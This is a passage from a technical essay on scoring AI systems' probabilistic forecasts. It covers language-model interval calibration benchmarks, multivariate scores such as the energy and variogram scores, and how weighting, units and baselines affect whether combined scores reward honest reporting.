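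This ambiguity affects the score, but whichever range the system picks should contain the outcome 90% of the time if the system's beliefs are calibrated. Coverage can be higher for quantities that take only whole numbers. In one of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid equal-tailed 80% intervals with the same expected score, but their chances of containing the outcome run from 80% to 100%. The ambiguity therefore doesn't explain coverage well below the stated level.

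### FermiEval

Language models' intervals often contain the correct answer at a rate well below the stated confidence level. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad competitions. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10 to the power of 13. The models answered with a lower and an upper power of ten. The main tests covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, at stated levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. They used 500 test questions and another 500 for fitting corrections.

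On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference, for example in GPT-4o-mini's results.

| Stated level | Coverage when asked directly | Coverage from token probabilities | Score when asked directly | Score from token probabilities | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
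| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The token-probability method uses the model's probabilities for different exponents instead of asking it for a range. At the 90% level, it raised coverage by 22 points but made the score worse, because the added penalty for wider intervals was larger than the reduction in penalties for misses.

The recalibration uses conformal prediction, a method that corrects ranges using past errors. For each of the 500 fitting questions, it measures how far the answer fell outside or inside the stated range. It then finds the margin that would have made the ranges contain the required share of answers, and moves both ends of every new range outward by that margin. Coverage came close to the stated level for all the models, and the average score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. The method guarantees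 coverage only on average across questions, and only if new questions resemble the old ones. The evaluator produces the corrected range, so its good coverage doesn't mean that the model has learned to report its uncertainty.

FermiEval's score rewards honest quantiles. It is the Winkler score applied to the exponents, and because the logarithm is an increasing function, the 5th percentile of the exponent corresponds to the 5th percentile of the quantity. Epstein and colleagues include a proof. The prompt, however, specifies a "confidence interval" at the given percentage instead of those quantiles, and the model is supposed to use a single power of ten if at least that percentage of its probability lies there. That rule describes the shortest interval. Suppose a model gives 91% to an exponent of 6 and 9% to an exponent of 7. At the 90% level, it should answer 6 to 6 under this rule, which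 has an expected score of 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. The equal-tailed range, 6 to 7, would score 1 (own calculation). The token-probability method has a similar mismatch, because it selects the smallest set of exponents with enough probability but is scored as if it gave an equal-tailed interval.

These mismatches distort the scores but cannot account for 65% coverage at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if drawing on only a random slice of its own distribution, which would cap coverage at the size of the slice. They prove that, if so, an evaluator could recover the true 5th and 95th percentiles by asking many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the intervals' lower ends and the 95th percentile of their upper ends. The flat coverage fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit the simpler one that small models give much the same range whatever percentage is in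 the prompt.

### QuantSightBench

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven larger models on forecasts. Its 1,000 questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One question was how large the shortfall in silver supply would be for 2025. The models answered from the question alone, with background information, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

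When models could use the search tool, their 90% intervals contained the outcome from 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Search helped open-weight models most and the strongest models less. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times, probably because models search longer on harder questions. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. In a separate test, three models had background information but no search tool. Their 80%, 90% and 95% intervals all contained the outcome less often than stated, and the shortfall grew with the stated level.

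GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68.2% of outcomes when the prompt named no percentage and 75.3% when it specified 90%. The average score also improved with the 90% prompt, from 11.44 to 7.32. But even that prompt specifies only a "lower, median, upper", not how much probability to leave on each side of the interval.

Qin and Andriushchenko compute the interval score on logarithms so that questions about millions don't outweigh questions about percentages. This still rewards reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, but it measures errors as ratios. With natural logarithms, a range of 100 to 200 has a width of 0.69, and an outcome of 400 adds a penalty of 13.9 (own calculation). The method works only for positive quantities. Ranking models by this score also gives different results from ranking them by coverage. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a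 clearly better score.

### Which uncertainty the range should include

Even a prompt that specifies the percentiles can leave unclear which sources of error the range should reflect. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 population statistics such as disease rates and salaries. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Conformal recalibration, which here scaled each correction to the width of the stated range, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. A sample prompt uses the term "95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage normally means sampling error alone. A model that read it that way would state a narrow range even if it was unsure of the percentage itself. This could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all.

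In a small additional experiment, web search made the estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. This result may differ from QuantSightBench's because Hobor and colleagues asked for unpublished statistics that they had computed from raw data, so a search could turn up a similar but wrong number.

Newer models still have this problem. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate causal effects from simulated data, collected 2,231 intervals from twelve models. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 46% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was acceptable but the interval was too narrow, and half of these intervals would have had to be at least 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect. Coverage was 79% when the agents could measure every variable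 directly and 29% with the noisiest measurements, which suggests that their intervals left out much of the measurement error. The benchmark's own interval score would not fully discourage overly narrow intervals, because it caps the loss on each task at 10. Larger misses add nothing to the loss beyond that cap, so a system that expects a few very large misses can improve its score by narrowing its interval.

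The best result so far comes from a study that specified both the percentiles and the sources of error. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six models to predict the results of economics studies, mostly randomised experiments, from their published plans. Vivalt requested quantiles, including the 10th and 90th percentiles, and told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling variability. Across up to 1,459 questions from 36 papers, five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, close to the intended 80%, while the sixth, GPT-5.1, had 65.3%.

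The improvement can't be confidently credited to the clearer prompt, because the study also used newer models, a different kind of question and a lower stated level, where shortfalls tend to be smaller. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tested in both QuantSightBench and this study. GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short of the stated level each time, while Claude Opus 4.6's shortfall dropped from 16 points to at most about 5. A direct test would give the same models the same questions and vary only the wording of the request.

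## Multidimensional claims and the energy score

The city's fourth question asks about wind and rainfall together. Separate forecasts for each cannot answer it because they omit dependence, the tendency of the two to be high or low together. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, discuss compound weather events, in which several hazards combine to cause serious harm although none is extreme by itself. To forecast such an event, a system has to state a joint distribution, which gives probabilities to combinations of values.

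The standard score for a joint distribution is the energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced as an extension of the CRPS. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the stated distribution F, each a list of numbers such as (wind, rainfall), and let y be the list that actually occurs. Then

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ᵝ − ½E‖X − X′‖ᵝ

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each component. As in the CRPS, the first term measures distance from the outcome and the second gives credit for stated spread. The exponent β can be any number strictly between 0 and 2. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, describe 1 as the usual choice.

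Suppose a forecaster's belief is a distribution with independent draws Y and Y′. By reporting F instead, the forecaster raises its expected score by

E‖X − Y‖ᵝ − ½E‖X − X′‖ᵝ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖ᵝ

This quantity is zero if F matches the belief and positive otherwise, so the energy score is strictly proper for distributions with finite E‖X‖ᵝ. For heavy-tailed quantities, where even the mean may be infinite, Ziel and Berk relay the advice to choose a small β.

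At β = 2, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the stated mean and the outcome, so the forecaster has no reason to report spread or dependence truthfully. Dropping the spread term is worse because, as with the CRPS, the forecaster then scores best by stating no spread. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds this fault in tuning traffic simulators on the average squared error of individual runs. Such tuning pushes the simulator's random variation towards zero even if real drivers vary. If only the closest of N runs is scored instead, the best setting changes with N.

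An evaluator with m independent joint draws x₁, …, xₘ can estimate the energy score without bias:

ES = (1/m) Σ‖xᵢ − y‖ᵝ − (1/(2m(m − 1))) ΣΣ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ᵝ

This is the corrected CRPS formula with distances between lists in place of distances between numbers. The number of pairs grows with the square of m, so for large samples Ziel and Berk suggest averaging over only some of the pairs.

### One formula for several kinds of answer

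For a single quantity, Euclidean distance is the ordinary distance between two numbers, so the energy score with β = 1 is the CRPS. For a yes-or-no question with outcomes coded 0 and 1, the energy score is the Brier score for every β, because the only possible distances are 0 and 1, and raising either to the power β leaves it unchanged. With β = 1, a single best guess scores its distance from the outcome, as it does under the CRPS.

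Questions with several categories fit too. Code each category as a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so that any two categories are √2 apart. If the stated probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and category k happens, the energy score with β = 1 is

√2(1 − pₖ) − ½√2(1 − Σpᵢ²) = (1 − 2pₖ + Σpᵢ²)/√2

The expression in brackets on the right is Brier's original multi-category score, so the two scores differ only by a constant factor.

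A range fits the energy score less directly because it gives only two quantiles, so there is no full distribution to draw X from. The interval score is still related, since it consists of two of the pinball losses that add up to the CRPS. The log score does not have the energy score's form.

Allen and colleagues place these scores in a larger family, called kernel scores, by replacing the distance in the formula with another measure of dissimilarity, ρ(x, x′). The score is proper if ρ is zero between identical points and ΣΣcᵢcⱼρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 for any set of points and any weights cᵢ that add up to zero. This inequality keeps the expected gain from misreporting at or below zero. An evaluator can therefore choose a ρ that meets these conditions and suits the question, and use the same formula.

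### Two power cuts

Suppose one power line serves two towns. In a storm, either both towns lose power or neither does, with equal probability. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts, all of which correctly give each town a 50% chance of losing power (own calculations, with β = 1).

| Forecast | Sum of the two Brier scores | Energy score | Log score of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
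| Both or neither (true) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.693 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.427 | 1.386 |
| Exactly one | 0.5 | 0.646 | infinite |

If both towns lose power, the outcome is (1, 1). A draw from the true forecast is equally likely to be (1, 1), at distance 0, or (0, 0), at distance √2, so the distance term is 0.707. Two draws from that forecast differ by √2 half the time, so the spread term is half of 0.707, or 0.354. Subtracting it leaves a score of 0.354. The independent forecast puts a quarter of its probability on each of the four combinations. Their distances from (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and √2, which average 0.854. The average distance between two draws is also 0.854, and subtracting half of it leaves a score of 0.427. By symmetry, the scores are the same if neither town loses power.

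The Brier scores cannot distinguish the forecasts because each score covers only one town. But a utility deciding how many repair crews to keep on call would care whether the chance of both towns losing power is 50%, 25% or zero.

β affects how much the dependence counts. The independent forecast scores 21% worse than the true one at β = 1 and 34% worse at β = 0.5 (own calculation). At β = 2, the energy score equals the sum of the two Brier scores, so the two forecasts score the same.

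### Why wrong dependence can cost so little

Dependence between components does not affect the average squared distance between a draw and the outcome, because that average is the sum of the average squared differences in each component. The energy score is sensitive to dependence only because it takes the square root before averaging. With many mostly unrelated components, the squared differences tend to average out, so the distance hardly varies and taking the square root before averaging rather than after makes little difference.

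Suppose there are ten such pairs of towns, each pair on its own line and unrelated to the others. A forecast that treats all twenty towns as independent scores only 0.8% worse than the true one, even though it is wrong about every pair (own calculation). If the evaluator computes the energy score exactly, the gap is the same whatever happens, so it would show up on the first storm. But if the evaluator estimates the score from 100 draws per forecast, the random error in the gap measured on one storm is about five times the gap.

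Pinson and Tastu (2013) raised this concern in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. They simulated two normally distributed quantities and measured how much a wrong correlation increased the score, relative to that of a perfect forecast. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.4, the score increased by less than 2%. Treating two perfectly correlated quantities as independent increased it by only 7.4%. The increase from this error grew with the number of quantities but stayed below 15% for up to 300 of them.

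### The variogram score

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed an alternative aimed at dependence in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). For each pair of components i and j, the variogram score compares how far apart the two values were with how far apart the forecast expected them to be:

VS(F, y) = ΣΣ wᵢⱼ(|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

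The weights wᵢⱼ are usually 1 and the exponent p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The score is proper if the forecast's moments of order 2p are finite. For the two towns, the true forecast scores 0, the independent forecast scores 0.5 and the "exactly one" forecast scores 2 (own calculation; the formula counts the pair in both orders).

But a forecast that both towns will certainly lose power also scores 0. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the average gap between components. Adding 10 metres per second to the forecast wind speed at every weather station doesn't change the gaps, so it doesn't change the score. An evaluator therefore needs to combine the variogram score with a score for the individual quantities.

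Another option is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of the variances and of how each pair of quantities varies together:

DSS(F, y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ)

For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score ranks forecasters exactly as the log score does. It gives the same score to distributions with the same mean and covariance, so it isn't strictly proper. Estimating it from samples requires more draws than there are quantities.

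### Simulation studies that disagree

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, and found the same small percentage changes in the energy score. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a stated one of 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. They nevertheless concluded that the energy score detects wrong dependence well. They argued that percentage change is the wrong measure, because a small difference is easy to detect if it hardly varies from one outcome to the next. They preferred the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error.

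By that measure, the energy score was nearly as sensitive as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data especially well. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score's statistic reached about 4, strong evidence of a difference, if the stated correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reached that level at 0.4 and −0.4, and the variogram score at 0.6 and −0.5.

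Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, used more realistic data. They fitted eight forecasting models to sets of eight exchange rates, interest rates or commodity indices, then let each model in turn generate the "true" outcomes. The average score across the eight models was 1.23 times the true model's score under the energy score, 2.79 times under the variogram score with p = 0.5, and 78 times with p = 2. When a model of changing correlations generated the outcomes, a wrong model beat the true one on a single outcome about 32% of the time under the variogram score with p = 0.5, around 40% under the energy score and over 50% under the variogram score with p = 2.

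The variogram score with p = 2 had both the largest relative differences and the most errors, because a few huge values dominated its average. This supports Ziel and Berk's objection to judging scores by relative differences, but not their favourable ranking of the energy score, which still made more errors than the best variogram score.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested scores under harder conditions in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They used 19 kinds of forecast error, with only 30 outcomes for each. They set the size of each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows how often other scores detected four of these errors, averaged over different numbers of variables and using the most favourable number of draws.

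| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high for one variable | 74% | 76% | 43% | 37% |
| Mean too high for all variables | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Correlation missing between all variables | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlation missing within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |

Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as well as the log score does. The Dawid–Sebastiani score had an advantage in these four tests because the data were normally distributed. It failed when the true distribution had several clusters.

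A test based on solar power gave different results. Marcotte and colleagues treated a model fitted to real production data as the truth, with 9,864 variables and 100 draws per forecast. The energy and variogram scores always detected the removal of all correlations, while the CRPS detected it no more often than the false-alarm rate. But when they added a small constant to every variable, the CRPS always detected the change, the energy score only 19% of the time and the variogram score almost never. Errors were easier to find in this test, as the log score detected all of them.

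These results are compatible. The energy score seems adequate for two or three quantities and several hundred resolved questions. With dozens of quantities and few outcomes, similar energy scores are weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good. In that case, the evaluator should add a score that is sensitive to whichever error matters most.

### Combining scores in weather and downscaling models

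Developers of weather models face the same problem in training. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained three versions of a global model: one on the CRPS at each grid point, one on the energy score of the whole global field, and one on a local energy score for each point and its 16 nearest neighbours. The three were about equally skilful outside the tropics. In the tropics, the local version did best and the global energy score version did somewhat worse than the other two.

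The local score is not strictly proper, because it is unaffected by errors in the dependence between distant places. Lang and colleagues therefore added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1, which makes the total strictly proper. In a second set of experiments with twelve losses, neither the CRPS nor the global energy score alone produced realistic small-scale variation. Scoring large and small spatial patterns separately helped considerably, and the weights on the scales and variables mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

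Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience in *MUNDO* with temporal downscaling, which reconstructs fine time steps from coarse records. In some of their spatial systems, a model trained only on the energy score produced too much fine-scale variation, so they added either a variogram term or a CRPS term computed on spatial frequencies. They initially weighted the added term to be about as large as the energy score. This is a practical starting point, but scoring theory doesn't determine the weight, because any positive weight leaves the total strictly proper.

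### Metres per second plus millimetres

*Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008), a conference paper on surface winds, describes having the same unit as the observed variable as an advantage of the energy score. This applies when all components share a unit, as the two components of a wind vector do. For wind and rainfall, Euclidean distance adds squared metres per second to squared millimetres, so the choice of units determines how much weight each component gets.

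Suppose system A's single best guess is wrong by 10 metres per second and 20 millimetres, and system B's by 2 metres per second and 40 millimetres. Their distances from the outcome are 22.4 and 40.0, so A scores better. If the evaluator records rainfall in centimetres, the distances become 10.2 and 4.5, and B does (own calculation). Both versions of the score are strictly proper, so an honest report is best either way. The units affect only how the score ranks imperfect forecasts and which component a system gains most from improving.

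The usual remedy is to divide each component by a constant that reflects its normal variation. If the standard deviations across past storms are 8 metres per second for wind and 60 millimetres for rain, A's distance is 1.29 and B's is 0.71, whichever units the evaluator starts with (own calculation). This still assumes that one standard deviation of wind matters as much as one of rain, which is a judgement. A city with weak roofs and good drains might reasonably weight wind more heavily. An evaluator makes the same kind of judgement when adding up scores from separate questions.

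The evaluator has to fix the constants in advance. If the evaluator instead divides by the spread that the system states, the system can improve its score by exaggerating that spread. With a normal belief about one quantity, an honest report has an expected score of 0.56, but stating an ever wider distribution lowers the expected score towards 0.23 (own calculation).

Dividing by the outcome, as percentage errors do, is also unsafe. Allen and colleagues note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because the report with the best expected score is then a reweighted version of the system's belief. For example, if the score is divided by the outcome, a system that thinks 10 and 100 millimetres of rain are equally likely would do best to put 91% on 10 millimetres (own calculation).

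Some scores avoid the problem. Changing a unit shifts every forecaster's log density score or Dawid–Sebastiani score by the same amount, which leaves the rankings unchanged. Ziel and Berk propose multiplying the average CRPS by an energy score for the copula, which describes how the quantities depend on each other once each value is replaced by its percentile. They multiply because the CRPS has a unit and the copula score has none, so a sum would be hard to interpret. However, converting outcomes to percentiles requires each quantity's true distribution, which is unknown, and the approximation they suggest needs many forecasts. In their tests on pairs of normal variables, the combined score was also less sensitive than the plain energy score.

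Lang and colleagues compute every loss separately for each weather variable and then add the results. This avoids combining different units in one distance, but the score then doesn't reflect dependence between variables such as wind and temperature.

### Scoring the combinations that matter

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for building scores around a particular purpose. The evaluator applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome, then compares the two using an ordinary proper score. A weighted sum of such scores is also proper, provided no weight is negative. The variogram score follows this recipe, with the gap between two components, raised to the power p, as the transformation and squared error as the ordinary score.

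The city could use the recipe to convert each combination of wind and rain into an estimated repair cost and compute the CRPS in dollars. It could also compute the Brier score for the event "wind above 40 metres per second and rainfall above 200 millimetres". Both scores depend on the joint forecast and avoid mixing units, but neither is strictly proper for the full distribution, because different joint distributions can imply the same costs or the same probability of the event. Adding an energy score with standardised components restores strict propriety.

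Allen and colleagues extend the threshold-weighted CRPS to joint forecasts by transforming the values before scoring them. If only values above a threshold matter, the evaluator raises every lower value to the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the energy score. This focuses the score on dangerous combinations without the distortion caused by scoring only the storms that turned out to be severe.

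### Joint forecasts from language models

Tests of language models have mostly covered one quantity at a time. FermiEval and QuantSightBench tested a separate range for each question. Vivalt asked many questions about each economics paper, but her coverage results treat each answer separately. Such results cannot show whether a model accounts for the likelihood that two effects in the same study will be large or small together.

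Asking for a joint distribution directly soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations. An evaluator can more easily sample from the distribution by asking for one complete scenario, such as "wind 43 metres per second, rainfall 120 millimetres", and repeating the prompt in fresh conversations so that the unbiased formula applies. Separate prompts for wind and rain would lose the dependence between them. If some components are still unresolved when the score is due, the evaluator needs a censored version of the energy score.

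The evaluator could test whether the model's scenarios contain useful information about the dependence between wind and rain by shuffling the rainfall figures among the replies to the same question. This keeps the separate distributions of wind and rain intact but breaks the link between them. If shuffling doesn't worsen the average energy score over many questions, either the scenarios contain no useful information about dependence or the test has too few outcomes to detect it. Trying the same shuffle on simulated data with a known correlation would help to tell these explanations apart.

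## Putting different scores on one scale

By the end of a storm season, the city has a Brier score for each landfall forecast and a CRPS in metres for each forecast of the highest wave. To choose between two AI systems, it wants a single total. The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

total = w₁S₁(p₁, y₁) + w₂S₂(p₂, y₂) + … + wₙSₙ(pₙ, yₙ)

Here Sᵢ is the scoring rule for question i, wᵢ is the weight and yᵢ is the outcome. The report pᵢ may be a probability, a range or a distribution.

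### Why any positive weights keep the total proper

Suppose every Sᵢ is proper, and every weight is a positive number that depends on neither the reports nor the outcomes. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the outcomes are related, so the forecaster expects a total of

w₁E[S₁(p₁, y₁)] + w₂E[S₂(p₂, y₂)] + … + wₙE[Sₙ(pₙ, yₙ)]

Each report appears in only one term of the total. An honest report minimises that term, and multiplying the term by a positive constant doesn't change which report minimises it. Honest reports therefore minimise the total. If every Sᵢ is strictly proper, a dishonest report raises its own term and leaves the others unchanged, so the total is strictly proper too.

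The proof assumes that reports don't affect outcomes. If the city puts up barriers whenever the system forecasts many flooded homes, the system's report changes the number it is scored on. The proof also assumes that the forecaster can't choose its questions. Suppose a system is 70% confident on half the questions and 95% confident on the rest. Its expected average Brier score is 0.129 if it answers them all, and 0.048 if it answers only the half it is more confident about (own calculation). Finally, the proof assumes that the forecaster can set each report separately. A model too small to fit all its answers at once will get some of them wrong, and the weights given to the scores will influence which ones.

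Nothing in the proof limits the size of the weights. Propriety therefore permits every set of positive weights and selects none of them.

When scores are added together, the choice of units affects how much each one contributes to the total. Suppose a system's honest forecast of the highest wave is normal with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Its expected CRPS is 1.13 if the evaluator works in metres and 0.00113 in kilometres. An honest 70% probability of landfall has an expected Brier score of 0.21 whichever unit is used. The wave forecast therefore makes up 84% of the total in metres and 0.5% in kilometres. The table compares this system with two others, assuming that the honest system's beliefs are correct (own calculations).

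| System | Brier score | CRPS in metres | Total using metres | Total using kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest on both questions | 0.210 | 1.128 | 1.338 | 0.2111 |
| States double the standard deviation | 0.210 | 1.311 | 1.521 | 0.2113 |
| States 90% for landfall | 0.250 | 1.128 | 1.378 | 0.2511 |

The honest system wins in both units, as it must, but the other two swap places.

The way an evaluator averages scores can also give questions different weights. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a four-year contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated their forecasts daily. The organisers averaged the daily Brier scores within each question, then averaged across questions. Averaging all the daily scores in one step would have made a question open for 180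 days count about 26 times as much as one open for a week. When an event can close its question early, the outcome affects how much each day counts, which is why Metaculus keeps counting days up to the scheduled closing date.

### Fixed ranges and scales from past data

An evaluator can remove units by dividing each CRPS by the length of a range set in advance. With a range of 0 to 20 metres for wave height, the honest forecast scores 0.056 whatever unit the heights are measured in. The loss also lies between 0 and 1, like the Brier score, as long as the forecast and the outcome stay inside the range. ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark based on a strategy game, does this with ranges of 40, 60 and 2,000 for different quantities.

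Dividing by a constant keeps the score proper, but the range then determines the question's weight. If the question writer allows heights up to 40 metres instead of 20, the question counts half as much. Two kinds of question can also differ in influence even when their scores have the same limits. A forecaster who considers every value in the range equally likely expects a loss of 0.167, while one who considers yes and no equally likely expects 0.25 (own calculation).

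The other common constant is the typical size or variation of past outcomes, as in the earlier example of wind and rain. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, use this method to test language models on simulated civilisations in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The models state five quantiles for each of eleven quantities. The benchmark divides each quantile loss by a fixed scale for that quantity, except where it first transforms the values using

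φ(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

This transformation applies to a civilisation's treasury and population, and to increases in its culture. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, it can handle zero and negative values, but its results still depend partly on the unit. The gap between 100 and 200 is 0.69 on the transformed scale, but it is 0.09 if the same amounts are written in thousands, as 0.1 and 0.2 (own calculation). This doesn't matter in a game where the unit never changes.

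Dividing scores by a scale computed from past data keeps the total proper if the evaluator computes that scale without using the outcomes to be scored. But how much a quantity varied in the past is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. Tides can vary by metres, yet tide tables predict them to within centimetres. If scores on tide questions were divided by the tides' past variation, they would add almost nothing to the total, and a system that was ten times worse than another at forecasting tides might get only a slightly worse total.

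### Subtracting a baseline's score

Some questions are harder than others, so an evaluator may want to know how much a system improved on a simple baseline. Let b be a baseline forecast that doesn't depend on the system's report. The difference S(p, y) − S(b, y) is proper whenever S is, because the report doesn't affect S(b, y). CivWorldBench scores yes-or-no events this way, subtracting the model's Brier score from the Brier score of a base rate supplied in the prompt.

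Subtraction gives zero a clear meaning but leaves the units unchanged, so the difference between two scores in metres is still in metres. It also adjusts only partly for difficulty. ForecastBench, an AI forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Its main leaderboard subtracts the market price's own Brier score on each of these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that when the market's loss rose by one unit, the average forecaster's loss rose by only about two thirds of a unit. A system that happened to face questions on which the market had a high loss would therefore tend to look better. The effect was small for the benchmark's group of expert human forecasters. After adjusting for their mix of questions, their average difference from the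 market changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, where negative values are better.

### Dividing by a baseline's score

Dividing a forecast's score by the baseline's score removes units such as metres. The result often appears as a skill score, 1 − S(p, y)/S(b, y), where higher is better and zero means no improvement on the baseline. However, the baseline's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it weights the question differently depending on whether the event happens.

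Suppose the baseline probability of landfall is 20% and the system believes 50%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.64 after a landfall and 0.04 otherwise. The system therefore expects a ratio of

0.5 × (1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.5 × p²/0.04

which is lowest at p = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%. The table shows how strong the incentive is (own calculations).

| Stated probability | Ratio after a landfall | Ratio otherwise | Expected ratio | Expected skill score |
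|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.39 | 6.25 | 3.32 | −2.32 |
| 20% (copies the baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6% | 1.38 | 0.09 | 0.74 | +0.26 |

If each Brier score is divided by the baseline's score on the same question, a system that has better information than the baseline and reports its probabilities honestly can look far worse than the baseline. Honest reporting is penalized even when their estimates match. If both estimates are 20%, the system gets the best expected score by reporting 1.5%. Only a baseline of 50% avoids this distortion, because its Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

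Adding up the losses before dividing reduces the problem, because a single outcome has little effect on a large total. With ten independent questions like this one, the best report is about 45%, and with a hundred it is 49.6% (own calculation). However, *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) describes skill scores as improper in general, even when they are based on a proper score.

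CivWorldBench uses a ratio of totals for its numeric questions. It adds up the model's losses within each simulated world and family of quantities, then divides by the total loss of a forecast that extends the current trend. All the forecasts in one world depend on the same simulated history, so the distortion probably shrinks more slowly than it would with independent questions. The benchmark also limits each skill score to between −1 and 1, so a model with three times the trend forecast's loss gets the same −1 as one with twice the loss.

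An evaluator who wants a ratio can avoid the incentive problem by dividing by the baseline's expected loss, calculated from its own forecast. For a 20% baseline this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 whether or not the storm makes landfall, so the score stays proper. However, this method gives heavy weight to questions with confident baselines, so a question with a 1% baseline would count about 25 times as much as one with a 50% baseline (own calculation). Dividing by the spread of scores within a group of sampled answers, as GRPO does in training, raises a different problem because that spread depends on the reports.

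CivWorldBench combines its numeric and event scores with tests of other abilities by expressing each score as a share of the distance between a floor and an estimated ceiling. The ceiling assumes complete knowledge of the simulation except for future random draws. In the benchmark's standard setting, the ceilings are 0.68 for numeric skill and 0.11 for Brier gain, so a Brier gain of 0.01 counts as much as 0.06 of numeric skill (own calculation). This ratio depends on how predictable the game is, and an evaluator could rarely estimate a comparable ceiling for real events. Li and colleagues set the weights without using outside leaderboards, then found that the combined index correlated more closely with real-world forecasting results than a general measure of capability did. This suggests that the index measures something useful, though other weights might have worked equally well.

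### Log scores

Changing units shifts every forecaster's log density score by the same amount. The honest wave forecast has an expected log score of 2.11 in metres and −4.80 in kilometres, because every density is 1,000 times higher in kilometres, which lowers the score by ln 1,000 = 6.91. Doubling the stated standard deviation worsens the expected score by 0.32 in both units. Stating 90% for landfall instead of an honest 70% worsens the expected score by 0.15. These differences can be added without choosing a unit of length (own calculations).

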